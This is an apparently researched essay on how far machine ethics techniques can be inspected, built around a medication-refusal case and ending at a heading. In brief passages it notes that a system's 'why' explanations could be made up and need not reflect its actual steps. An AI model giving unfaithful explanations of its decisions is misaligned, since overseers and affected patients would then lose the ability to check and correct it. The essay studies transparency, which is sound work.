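# Transparency of ethical decisions made by machines: how far each technique can be inspected

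## Machine ethics and what it means to see how a decision was reached

Machine ethics, also called machine morality, artificial morality or computational ethics, is the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) distinguish it from computer ethics, which is about what people ought to do with their computers rather than what the machines themselves ought to do and how to get them to do it. One of their examples is a driverless train that must take one of two tracks, with five railway workers on one and a child on the other. The field also covers less dramatic cases, such as a program that advises a nurse when a patient refuses treatment.

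Machine ethics is a small and varied field. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) searched for systems that someone had built, or had described in enough detail for others to build, and found 49 papers on 48 machines. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) found no agreement on which ethical theory suits which domain or which technique suits which theory. The techniques also differ in how much of the path from the situation to the decision a person can inspect, which may matter more to a hospital or a regulator than the theory does.

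### Explicit ethical agents

Many machines have moral effects without making moral decisions. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorts machines by their internal workings. An ethical impact agent does good or harm, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty designed into it. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum, though nothing in its program represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent identifies the ethical information in a situation, processes it and judges what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something), as ordinary adults do.

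Moor describes explicit agents as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". A pill dispenser that locks after the maximum dose acts according to ethics. A program that weighs a patient's safety against the patient's wishes, and can decide in favor of either, may count as an explicit agent. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) grants that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines "agent", which leaves room to argue about whether an autopilot is one.

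The word "explicit" can mislead readers interested in transparency, because it is easily taken to mean "readable". By Moor's definition, a machine can be an explicit ethical agent even if nobody can read its ethics. Its ethical knowledge might come from a large hand-written script, but it might also come from training a neural network or from simulated evolution. Tolmeijer and colleagues use the word in roughly the sense of "readable", meaning that one can find an explicit agent's normative premises directly in its programming or reasoning process.

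Moor also suggests judging such machines by comparing their decisions with human ones, or by asking them for justifications and assessing those. Moor expects the justifications to be more convincing evidence because people disagree so much about ethics. That seems right, but a justification is evidence about a machine's decision procedure only if it has some connection with how the machine reached the decision.

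### Writing the principles or learning them

The usual classification of these systems comes from Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality*. In top-down design, people choose the ethical principles and write them into the software. In bottom-up design, people supply examples or feedback, and the system learns from them how to decide. Hybrid designs combine the two, typically by fixing a framework of values in advance and using a learning method to fill it in. According to Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, systems that work from predefined rules or from the consequences of actions are usually top-down, and systems that work from collections of judged examples are usually bottom-up. They add that the line between bottom-up and hybrid depends a good deal on who is classifying.

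Designers face hard choices whether they write rules for a machine or have it learn. Nallur points out that whoever writes the rules has to decide beforehand which ones to include. A situation that no one foresaw may fall outside all of them. Allen and colleagues add that philosophers' principles often recommend incompatible actions, or none. Learning only partly avoids these problems. In reinforcement learning, where a system adjusts its behaviour to rewards, somebody still has to decide what earns a reward. Allen and colleagues also worry that raising a machine the way people raise children would be unreliable, since the process is unreliable even with children.

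Builders can choose among several techniques along this range:

- An expert system is a program that applies specialists' knowledge, stored as explicit rules, to a case. In a medical setting, doctors and ethicists would supply the rules, and the program would work out which of them apply to the patient.
- Written rules can also stand alone, as a check on some other system. In the arrangement that Nallur calls a rule-based governor, the machine submits each plan to a module that allows it or blocks it.
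- A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer selects the next question, until the sequence arrives at a decision. People can write the questions themselves, or a program can derive them from cases that people have already decided.
- A heuristic is a shortcut that finds an acceptable answer without examining every possibility. A care robot that considered only the coming week, and ignored everything later, would be using one.
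- A neural network is a model whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights learned from examples. For ethical decisions the examples might be situations paired with people's verdicts, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to those verdicts.
- A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It can take a description of a moral problem in ordinary prose and return a recommendation, with reasons, in ordinary prose.

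### The medication case

A patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic is almost certain to cure it, but he refuses the drug out of a mistaken fear that it will harm him. He is a mentally competent adult, so nobody may force the treatment on him. The system has to recommend that the nurse either accept the refusal or try again to persuade him.

The medication case is modelled on MedEthEx, a prototype adviser for health workers whose patients reject a recommended treatment. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, took the system's three duties from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, leaving out justice: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. Each is a prima facie duty, which binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. MedEthEx scores every action on every duty, from −2 for a serious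 violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. The medication case uses the same scale but calls the first two duties "harm avoided" and "benefit".

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | +2 | −2 |
| Benefit | +2 | −2 |
| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +2 |

Trying again to persuade the patient scores +2 on harm avoided because it will probably prevent severe harm. Accepting his decision scores −2 on benefit because trying again would probably have improved his life significantly. Trying again lowers the autonomy score by only one point because the nurse argues with the patient but leaves the choice to him.

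The medication case combines the danger faced by one patient in the MedEthEx paper with another patient's reason for refusing treatment. All six figures come from the case of a man who refuses the same kind of antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The correct answer is to accept his decision, even though he will probably die. The mistaken fear comes from a patient with a passing virus who has heard false rumours that a medicine is unsafe. The doctor should accept that refusal too, because the medicine would only have eased some symptoms.

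This splice makes the table's +2 for autonomy doubtful. Anderson and colleagues give +2 for accepting a refusal only when the health worker believes the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 when the worker has doubts. To be fully autonomous, on their account, a decision must rest on a sufficient understanding of the medical situation and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. A patient who is wrong about what the drug will do to him lacks that understanding, and quite possibly has an irrational fear as well, so accepting his refusal should score +1. A hurried nurse who took the refusal at face value would enter +2. Nallur, retelling the antibiotic example without the religious motive, treats the patient as less than fully autonomous and reports that the advice is to try again.

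### Encoding, procedure and justification

The nurse's one-point error is in the encoding, the step that turns a real situation into the inputs a system works on. In the medication case, encoding represents a frightened man in hospital as six numbers. The procedure is the series of steps from those inputs to a decision. The justification is the moral reasons for using these rules, weights or examples rather than others.

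Zhong and colleagues divide the field similarly, into the source of ethical guidance, the method of decision and the evaluation of the result. Their "decision" is close to the procedure, and much of the justification falls under their "source". They give encoding no separate heading, a common omission that is unfortunate for anyone who wants to check a decision about a particular patient.

In comparisons of techniques, visibility is a property of the procedure. A procedure has full visibility if a person can read every step, however slowly, and reach the same decision as the machine by following the steps by hand. It has partial visibility if a person can read only some of the steps, or only an approximation of them.

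Jeremy, a program Anderson and colleagues built before MedEthEx, is simple enough that a user can check its decisions by hand. It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. For each person and each action, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure, scored from −2 to 2, and one of three likelihoods, scored 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplies the two scores, adds up the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose that trying again is very likely to be very pleasurable for the patient, who recovers, and somewhat likely to be somewhat displeasurable for the nurse. The total for trying again is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5, or 1.1.

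Checking Jeremy's arithmetic by hand does not show why someone entered "very likely" in the form, or why pleasure should be the only thing that counts. Most ethicists think other things count too. Anderson and colleagues note that the theory could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, and Jeremy's arithmetic would be just as easy to follow in that case.

MedEthEx uses a subtler principle, which the program derived from a handful of cases that ethicists had already judged. Under this principle, the health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or deny the patient a large benefit. In the table, accepting scores +2 on autonomy, which marks the refusal as fully autonomous, so the advice is to accept it. If that score were +1, the refusal would not be fully autonomous, and because accepting it would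 allow severe harm, the advice would be to try again. Both results follow strictly from the principle, and a reader can check them by hand. But checking the principle would not show whether +2 was the wrong score for this man, because someone would have to ask him why he was refusing.

MedEthEx addresses part of this problem with an interface that asks the user questions about the case and follows fixed paths from the answers to the scores. This makes some of the encoding readable too, since one can see which answers produce a +1 and which a +2. But answering the questions still takes judgement. The nurse has to decide at the bedside whether the patient really understands what will happen to him, and the program receives only the answer.

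The principle also does not include its justification. It treats harm more strictly than lost benefit, since any harm is enough to warrant a challenge while a loss of benefit has to be severe, but it comes without an argument for the difference. The difference came from the verdicts in the training cases, for which Anderson and colleagues relied on the intuitions of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and of the project's own ethicist, whose views they describe as reflecting a general consensus. They say so openly in their paper. If they had consulted ethicists with other views, the program might have learned a different principle that was just as easy to read.

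## Deciding what must be visible, and to whom

MedEthEx's scores and principle would fit on one sheet of paper, but not everyone with a stake in the patient's case could use them. The nurse has a few minutes to decide whether to argue with the patient. If he dies, an investigator will want to know what the nurse typed in, and when. His family may want only an account they can understand and dispute, rather than the principle or the log.

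A hospital should settle these needs before it chooses a technique. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, point out that designers have to build transparency in, and that this can be very difficult with neural networks or with systems that keep learning. If the hospital buys a product before deciding what must be visible, it may be able to require only what the product already shows.

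### Who needs to see what

At least six groups may need to see something of the decision in the medication case:

- The user is the nurse, who needs a simple way to understand what the system is doing and why, and so how far to trust it. For a care robot, Winfield and colleagues imagine a user asking what it would do if she forgot to take her medicine.
- The affected person is the patient. He needs to know which facts about him the system used and what they led to, in words plain enough for him to object.
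- The developer has to find the cause of a wrong recommendation and correct it.
- A certifier decides whether the system is safe to use. That takes at least a technical specification and evidence of how the maker tested the system. It may also take the source code, the materials for repeating the tests and, if the system learns, details of its training data.
- An accident investigator has to reconstruct a single case. Winfield and colleagues take the aircraft flight recorder as their model, and would ideally add a record of the machine's internal decision process.
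- A court, with its lawyers and expert witnesses, draws on what the other groups have. It may also want evidence about the maker's conduct, such as an ethical risk assessment.

### The IEEE 7001 levels

IEEE P7001 was the draft of a transparency standard for autonomous systems, which the engineering association IEEE (2021) published as IEEE 7001-2021. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of a decision and in a form meaningful to the stakeholder.

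The draft has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each level above 0 names a property that an assessor can find present or absent. Winfield and colleagues give these shortened definitions for robots:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
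| 1 | A user manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the previous action in displayed or spoken text | As level 2, in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added |
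| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions added |
| 5 | Not defined | As level 4, with tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another. The users' levels do not, so a designer can offer the simulation without the manual.

The scheme's main attraction is that it is easy to test whether a feature is present, but this is also its weak point. An assessor can confirm in a minute that a robot has a "why" function, but it is much harder to establish whether its answers give the actual cause of the action. A function that made up plausible reasons would appear to reach level 3 while failing the drafters' own definition of transparency. The working group was aware of a similar problem. Its members debated whether a log alone is enough or whether people need an explanation of it, given that an explanation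 generated by the system is an interpretation and can introduce its own errors.

The five groups also don't clearly cover the patient in the medication case. He does not operate the system, so he is not obviously a user. The closest other group is bystanders, and level 1 for that group requires only that the machine identify itself as a machine.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a buyer learns almost nothing from a bare statement that a product complies. Winfield and colleagues call such a statement misleading and ask for the level reached for each group. They also show how to use the scale in advance, with a fictional company that specifies a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. The company asks for level 3 for accident investigators and records that it does not ask for more because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Recording the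 reasons for leaving something out is good practice because reviewers can then challenge them.

### Tying the minimum to risk

Under the IEEE scheme, an ethical risk assessment of the particular product should guide the choice of level. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, try to set minimums for whole classes of system. They arrange interpretability in four levels, roughly in order of how hard each is to build:

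1. A black box, whose internal reasoning nobody can see.
2. A black box with post-hoc explanations, which a second model or method supplies.
3. Algorithmic transparency, a formal understanding of how the system learns. In practice they look for logical rules or probabilistic limits that bound what the system will do.
4. Decomposability, an intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision.

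Their recommended minimum depends on what the agent is for and how large it is:

| Kind of agent | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Black box that people are to trust in a narrow task | Explanations or sequences of decisions that stay consistent across important subgroups of people |
| Single-purpose agent | Algorithmic guarantees about behaviour |
| General-purpose agent | The same guarantees, plus explanations during processing or decomposability for particular tasks |
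| Very large model, or many agents together | Strong algorithmic guarantees about behaviour |
| Large-scale agent with several kinds of stakeholder | The strong guarantees, plus intuitive explanations in both algorithmic and textual form |

The argument for the sliding scale is that a larger system has more power to affect the world and is therefore exposed to more risk. Vijayaraghavan and Badea give the example of a program that sorts the news to show its owner cheerful stories first. It probably needs no transparency if only one person uses it, but if it were sold to the public, it might feed people's existing opinions back to them and help to polarise a population.

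This works well for harms that accumulate over many users, but less well for the medication adviser, which does one job and so needs only guarantees about its behaviour. Suppose the maker proves that the program never advises accepting a refusal that scores below +2 on autonomy when the patient faces severe harm. If the nurse wrongly entered +2, the program could advise accepting the refusal without breaking the guarantee, and the patient would probably die. A guarantee limits a system's outputs for given inputs and can hold even when nobody can read any of the system's steps, while only decomposability comes close to full visibility.

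Vijayaraghavan and Badea might well accept an exception here, since they treat every moral decision as potentially high-stakes. They also describe their minimums as general safety rules based on limited evidence. Their distinction between developers and end users is more convincing. Developers can alter a system's objectives or training, but end users need reasons in text or another familiar form before they can correct anything. Vijayaraghavan and Badea suggest that the written reasoning of language models could provide these reasons, but this depends on whether that reasoning matches the steps the model took.

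### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European Union law already settles some of these choices. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Articles 13 and 14 oblige organisations to provide it without waiting for a request.

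The Court of Justice of the EU settled what this information has to be in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed indicated very good credit. A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the intervals behind those values. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding twelve months, so that she could check the answer.

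The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

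A hospital could therefore give a patient a complete decision trace from a fully visible system and still break the law. The trace remains useful under the ruling, because a company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

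The suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the decision is convenient for builders, perhaps too convenient. Anyone can do this for a black box by changing an input and running it again, without learning anything about the procedure inside. The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation of that procedure, and a cautious hospital would provide both.

The GDPR may still apply to the medication adviser if the nurse who takes the final decision routinely does what the screen recommends. Dun & Bradstreet only supplied CK's score, and it was the operator that refused the contract, but the Court still required Dun & Bradstreet to explain.

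### Article 86 of the AI Act, and what applies now

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can demand an explanation of a decision about them that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if the decision is not fully automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

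The right in Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The annex's other areas include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*). Medical devices come under the separate Annex I, so a bedside adviser that counts as a medical device falls outside Article 86 unless its purpose also appears in Annex III.

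The European Parliament and Council postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), largely because the technical standards were late. They did not change the date for Article 86.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 | Has the date moved? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | Applies | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Applies from 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain | No |
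| AI Act, main high-risk rules for Annex III uses | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, main high-risk rules for Annex I products, including medical devices | Applies from 2 August 2028 | Yes, from 2 August 2027 |

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies before December 2027, because it gives rights against high-risk systems and the legislators postponed the provisions that classify a system as high-risk. A company could argue that until then no system counts as high-risk for the purposes of Article 86. A claimant could answer that the legislators moved many dates but chose not to move the one for Article 86. The company's reading seems slightly stronger, but a hospital would be unwise to rely on it.

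It is also unclear how much an Article 86 explanation must contain. In a case about the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria, a Sofia court has asked the Court of Justice whether a consumer can demand the algorithm itself. It also asked whether a court can require the source code, according to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). A second case concerns whether an expert's check of the result is a sufficient explanation. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued in May that neither case could yet succeed on Article 86, which did not apply then.

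The AI Act leaves the GDPR's duties in place, so an organisation may owe explanations under both. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on amending the GDPR (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the existing articles remain in force until the Council and Parliament agree on a new text.

### A requirement for the medication case

The law sets a minimum for what the patient can learn but specifies much less about what a hospital's own investigators need. The following requirement covers both. It does not specify a technique, but its fourth item excludes any technique whose steps a person cannot follow. This condition is strict because a wrong recommendation can kill and the inputs are few enough to check by hand. The hospital does not require a general "what would you do if" function, because the system answers only one kind of question. The sample sizes and time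 limits are illustrative. The auditor draws the 30 cases at random.

1. **Encoding.** The nurse records the patient's reason for refusing in his own words, next to the inputs. *Unmet if* a second clinician, reading only those words and the medical notes, scores the patient's autonomy differently in more than three of the 30 cases.
2. **Nurse.** Before the nurse acts, the screen shows the recommendation, every input and the source of each input. It also names one input whose change would reverse the recommendation, or states that no single change would. *Unmet if* the auditor reruns any of the cases with changed inputs and finds the statement false.
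3. **Patient.** Before the nurse acts on the recommendation, the patient receives an account of at most 150 words in plain language. It covers the facts about him that the system used, how they led to the recommendation and which different fact would have changed it. He can correct a fact and have the case run again. *Unmet if* any account omits one of these points or contradicts the decision trace.
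4. **Certifier.** The maker supplies the whole procedure in writing. A clinician who had no part in building the system applies it by hand to the recorded inputs. *Unmet if* the clinician's result differs from the system's in even one case.
5. **Investigator.** The hospital keeps a time-stamped decision trace for ten years. It contains the inputs, every step, the recommendation, the text on the screen, the software version and what the nurse finally did. *Unmet if* any trace lacks one of these, or if replaying it on the same version gives a different recommendation.
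6. **Developer.** Within five working days of a report of a wrong recommendation, the developer identifies the question, input, rule, weight or example responsible. *Unmet if* correcting that item and rerunning the case leaves the recommendation unchanged.
7. **Court.** A signed file gives the justification for every rule, weight or set of examples: who chose it, for what moral reasons and over what objections. *Unmet if* anything in the current version has no entry.

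## Following a decision through an expert system or written rules

A hospital that wants an outside clinician to be able to apply the whole procedure by hand will probably consider expert systems and written rules first. An expert system keeps its facts, rules and inference engine separate. The facts describe the particular case, and the rules are if-then statements that hold for every case. The inference engine is a general program that compares the rules with the facts and adds whatever follows to the facts.

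### The medication case as five rules

Five rules are enough for the medication case. Rule 4 is the principle from MedEthEx, and the others connect it to the nurse's scores and to a recommendation.

1. If accepting the refusal scores below +2 on respect for autonomy, the refusal is not fully autonomous.
2. If accepting it scores below 0 on harm avoided, harm would follow.
3. If accepting it scores −2 on benefit, a large benefit would be lost.
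4. If the refusal is not fully autonomous, and either harm would follow or a large benefit would be lost, try again.
5. If rule 4 does not apply, accept the refusal.

An engine that uses forward chaining starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, and repeats until nothing new follows. If the nurse recognises that the patient's fear is mistaken and enters +1 for autonomy, the engine produces this trace:

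| Step | Rule | What it used | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Autonomy +1 | The refusal is not fully autonomous |
| 2 | 2 | Harm avoided −2 | Harm would follow |
| 3 | 3 | Benefit −2 | A large benefit would be lost |
| 4 | 4 | The results of steps 1, 2 and 3 | Try again |

Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion. The engine takes "try again" as its goal, finds that rule 4 could establish it, and makes the conditions of rule 4 its new goals. It repeats this until it needs a fact that only the nurse can supply, then prompts the nurse for it. This spares the user irrelevant questions.

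Both methods give the same recommendation but can leave different records. If the nurse takes the refusal at face value and enters +2, a backward-chaining engine can reject rule 4 at its first condition and move to rule 5 without collecting any information about harm. The trace would be correct and complete, but if the patient died, an investigator reading it would find no sign that anyone had considered the danger. A hospital that wants every input on record has to make the system collect all three scores, including those the engine does not need.

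### Computing the reasons from the rule

The trace lists steps, but the nurse and the patient will want reasons. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software project for judging actions under several ethical principles, each written as a logical formula. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, by Lindner and Möllney, describes how to compute the reasons for a judgement from the same formula that produced it.

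N stands for "the refusal is not fully autonomous", H for "harm would follow" and B for "a large benefit would be lost". Rule 4 recommends trying again when N ∧ (H ∨ B) is true, where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or".

A sufficient reason is a set of facts, all true in the case, that guarantees the result whatever else is true, but would not if any of them were removed. Logicians call it a prime implicant. Here the sufficient reasons are N ∧ H ("not autonomous and harm") and N ∧ B ("not autonomous and lost benefit").

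A necessary reason, or prime implicate, is a minimal condition whose failure would reverse the result. Lindner and Möllney find these by negating the formula. The negation of rule 4's condition is ¬N ∨ (¬H ∧ ¬B), so the two minimal ways to avoid the recommendation are making the refusal fully autonomous and removing both the harm and the lost benefit. Negating each of these gives the necessary reasons, N and H ∨ B.

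The necessary reasons identify an input whose change would reverse the advice, which the nurse's screen has to show. Raising the autonomy score to +2 would reverse it, but correcting the harm score alone would not, because the patient would still lose a large benefit. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) includes a formula with the same structure, in which breaking the either-or reason also takes two changes.

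HERA can also look for a necessary reason that is part of a sufficient one, an idea Lindner and Möllney adapt from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. In the medication case only N qualifies, since neither sufficient reason contains both H and B. The resulting explanation would be "try again, because the refusal is not fully autonomous". This is short, but it omits the danger to the patient's life, because the rule gives two grounds for concern where one would have been enough.

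Lindner and Möllney use a trolley example to describe a more severe form of this problem, which they call overdetermination. If pulling a lever kills two people, either death is enough to make the action impermissible. No necessary reason is then part of a sufficient one, so there is no short explanation. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) extends the method to sequences of actions, where the same thing happens. If a plan contains two bad actions, either one is enough to rule it out, so neither is necessary.

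These explanations describe the rule accurately, but they may include conditions the engine never checked in a particular run. If the engine stopped evaluating rule 4 once it found harm, it would not have read the benefit score, but "not autonomous and lost benefit" would still appear among the sufficient reasons. An investigator therefore needs the trace as well.

The method can also be slow, because the number of prime implicants can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Lindner and Möllney report that explaining one simple dilemma under the more complicated principle of double effect took several minutes on a desktop computer. They also note that a listener who does not know the principle may reasonably ask why causing a death counts against an action.

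### Rules with exceptions

Rule 5 makes accepting a refusal look like an afterthought, although most doctors would call it the starting point. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, argue that ethical rules are normally defaults, which hold unless there is an exception. Logic programming suits such rules. The author writes facts and rules, and a solver works out what follows from them. In one form of it, answer set programming, a rule can include the condition "not X", which the solver treats as met when it can safely assume that X is false. The medication case then becomes:

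```
accept    ← competent, refuses, not try_again
try_again ← not_autonomous, harm
try_again ← not_autonomous, large_loss
```

This version is easier to judge morally. A reader can see that a competent adult's refusal stands unless someone shows grounds for challenging it, and an ethicist can add another exception without rewriting the first line.

The drawback is that missing information can count as false. If the nurse leaves the question about harm blank and the lost benefit is small, the solver cannot derive "try again", so it accepts the refusal. The list of rules that fired would be the same if the nurse had answered that there was no harm. The trace should therefore record every assumption the solver made because information was missing.

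An answer set program can also have several solutions or none. For example, one author might write "accept unless there is reason to try again" and a colleague might add "try again unless there is reason to accept". If the program contains nothing else on the subject, the nurse accepts in one solution and tries again in the other. Every line is readable, but the program does not settle what she should do.

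Some moral distinctions are also lost when an argument is translated into formal logic. Bioethicists often argue that one fact is a reason for an act, and then that another fact undercuts that reason. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) formalises an argument of this kind in four logics, none of which has an operator for "is a reason for". The person formalising the argument has to find a substitute, and if it is too abstract, the connection between the reasons and the final obligation disappears. An ethicist who checks the formula may then not recognise the argument.

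### Arkin's ethical governor

Rules can also serve as a governor that checks the actions a planner proposes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed one for armed robots. It turns information about the situation into logical statements and tests the proposed action against a set of prohibitions and obligations. It vetoes lethal force if the action breaks any prohibition or if no obligation requires it. Dennis and Slavkovik report in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* that researchers later rebuilt the governor for health care.

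Each constraint in Arkin's governor has a logical formula for the machine and a description for people, so an operator can learn which constraint blocked an action. But the description and the formula can differ. In one example, the description forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings devoted to religion, art or science, while the formula tests whether the robot has identified its target and whether the target is near a cultural landmark. Someone who approves the description has not necessarily approved the formula, because its result depends on what counts as "near" and which landmarks are in the database.

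Dennis and Slavkovik also object that the governor's reasoning does not rest on a formal logical theory, so nobody can assume that its deductions are correct. They point out that it depends on accurate identification of targets "despite the fog of war", an assumption that Arkin's team openly acknowledged. They add that most work in machine ethics relies on a similar assumption without stating it. The medication rules do so too, because they need a reliable autonomy score from a nurse in a hurry.

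A governor's record explains only its vetoes. If the planner proposes a poor option that breaks no rule, the governor lets it through, and the record does not show why the planner preferred that option. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) therefore treats a governor as insufficient to guarantee that a robot takes the most ethical option. The governor may be fully visible while the system as a whole is only partly visible, particularly when the planner is a learned model.

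### What a proof adds to a trace

A trace covers only one case. To check cases that have not happened yet, a builder can use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a formal description of a system meets a stated requirement. In model checking, a common form of formal verification, a program searches every possible run of the described system for one that violates the requirement.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied this to machines that face ethical choices. Their system, ETHAN, is for emergencies that normal procedures don't cover, where a planner has to devise new plans. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it would violate. ETHAN prefers plans with less serious violations and, when the violations are equally serious, the plan with the fewest. According to Dennis and Slavkovik,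 the researchers verified ETHAN by replacing the planner with a component that produced plans with random labels, and the model checker covered every combination. This showed that ETHAN selects a plan only if the labels on all the other plans include something worse.

The medication rules are small enough for anyone to check every case without special tools. Each of the three scores has five possible values, which gives 125 combinations. The rules recommend trying again in 52 of them and accepting the refusal in the other 73. Checking them all proves that the system never recommends accepting a refusal that scores below +2 on autonomy when severe harm would follow. A set of traces could prove this only if it covered every combination.

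Neither proof covers the inputs, such as the nurse's scores or the planner's labels. ETHAN's result holds even if the planner labels every plan wrongly. The formal description may also differ from the real machine. Dennis and colleagues studied a robot that keeps people out of danger. They modelled its surroundings as a five-by-five grid and calculated how often it would succeed in a rescue. The figures differed greatly from those in their experiments, largely because the modelled environment differed from the real one.

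Verification can also reveal that readable rules do not do what their designers intended. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a smart home that had to respond to a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, which can permit an action with bad effects, but not if a bad effect is the means to a good one. The designers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses energy, and "people are safe" a value of +10. They expected the house to turn on the lights and start an evacuation.

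The house refused to evacuate people. They needed the lights on to see their way out, so the lights were a bad effect used as a means to safety. The principle therefore forbade the evacuation, even though its total value was +9. In the model as Dennis and Fisher print it, the plan also seems to break the condition that no intended effect may have a negative value, because the house intends the lights to be on. They discuss only the first problem, which lends some support to their view that people easily miss the consequences of rules like these.

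Dennis and Fisher conclude that it isn't enough for the people affected to read and approve the rules. They recommend also checking specific scenarios, such as whether the house always evacuates people in a fire, by day or night. Their team could not agree on a fix, though the two of them now lean towards treating energy use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that it no longer lies on the causal path to safety. This would presumably work, but it is slightly worrying that lives could depend on where a modeller places energy use in the causal model.

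A proof can therefore add a guarantee about every case the formal description covers. The patient's family cannot learn from it what happened in his case, and Dyoub and colleagues argue that verified behaviour is not enough to justify trust unless the decisions can also be explained.

### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that advised doctors on infections, shows how much explanation a trace can provide. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could question MYCIN during a consultation.

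In one example, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints its current goal, to find the organism's category, and lists the facts already established, that the organism is rod-shaped, stains Gram-negative and can grow with or without oxygen. Then it prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints the next goal up, which is to identify the organism.

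HOW works in the other direction. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, MYCIN identifies the rule it used. For the Gram stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a "history tree" of each goal, the rules it tried for that goal and whether each rule succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. MYCIN also generated its English explanations from the rules, using a template for each of the 60 building blocks that made up the rules. Changing a rule therefore changed its explanation too, which is an advantage over Arkin's separate descriptions.

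In the medication case, a nurse who asked HOW the system knew that the refusal was not fully autonomous would get rule 1 and then "You said so". This answer accurately shows the point at which the system stops applying rules and relies on what a person encoded.

### What Clancey found missing from the rules

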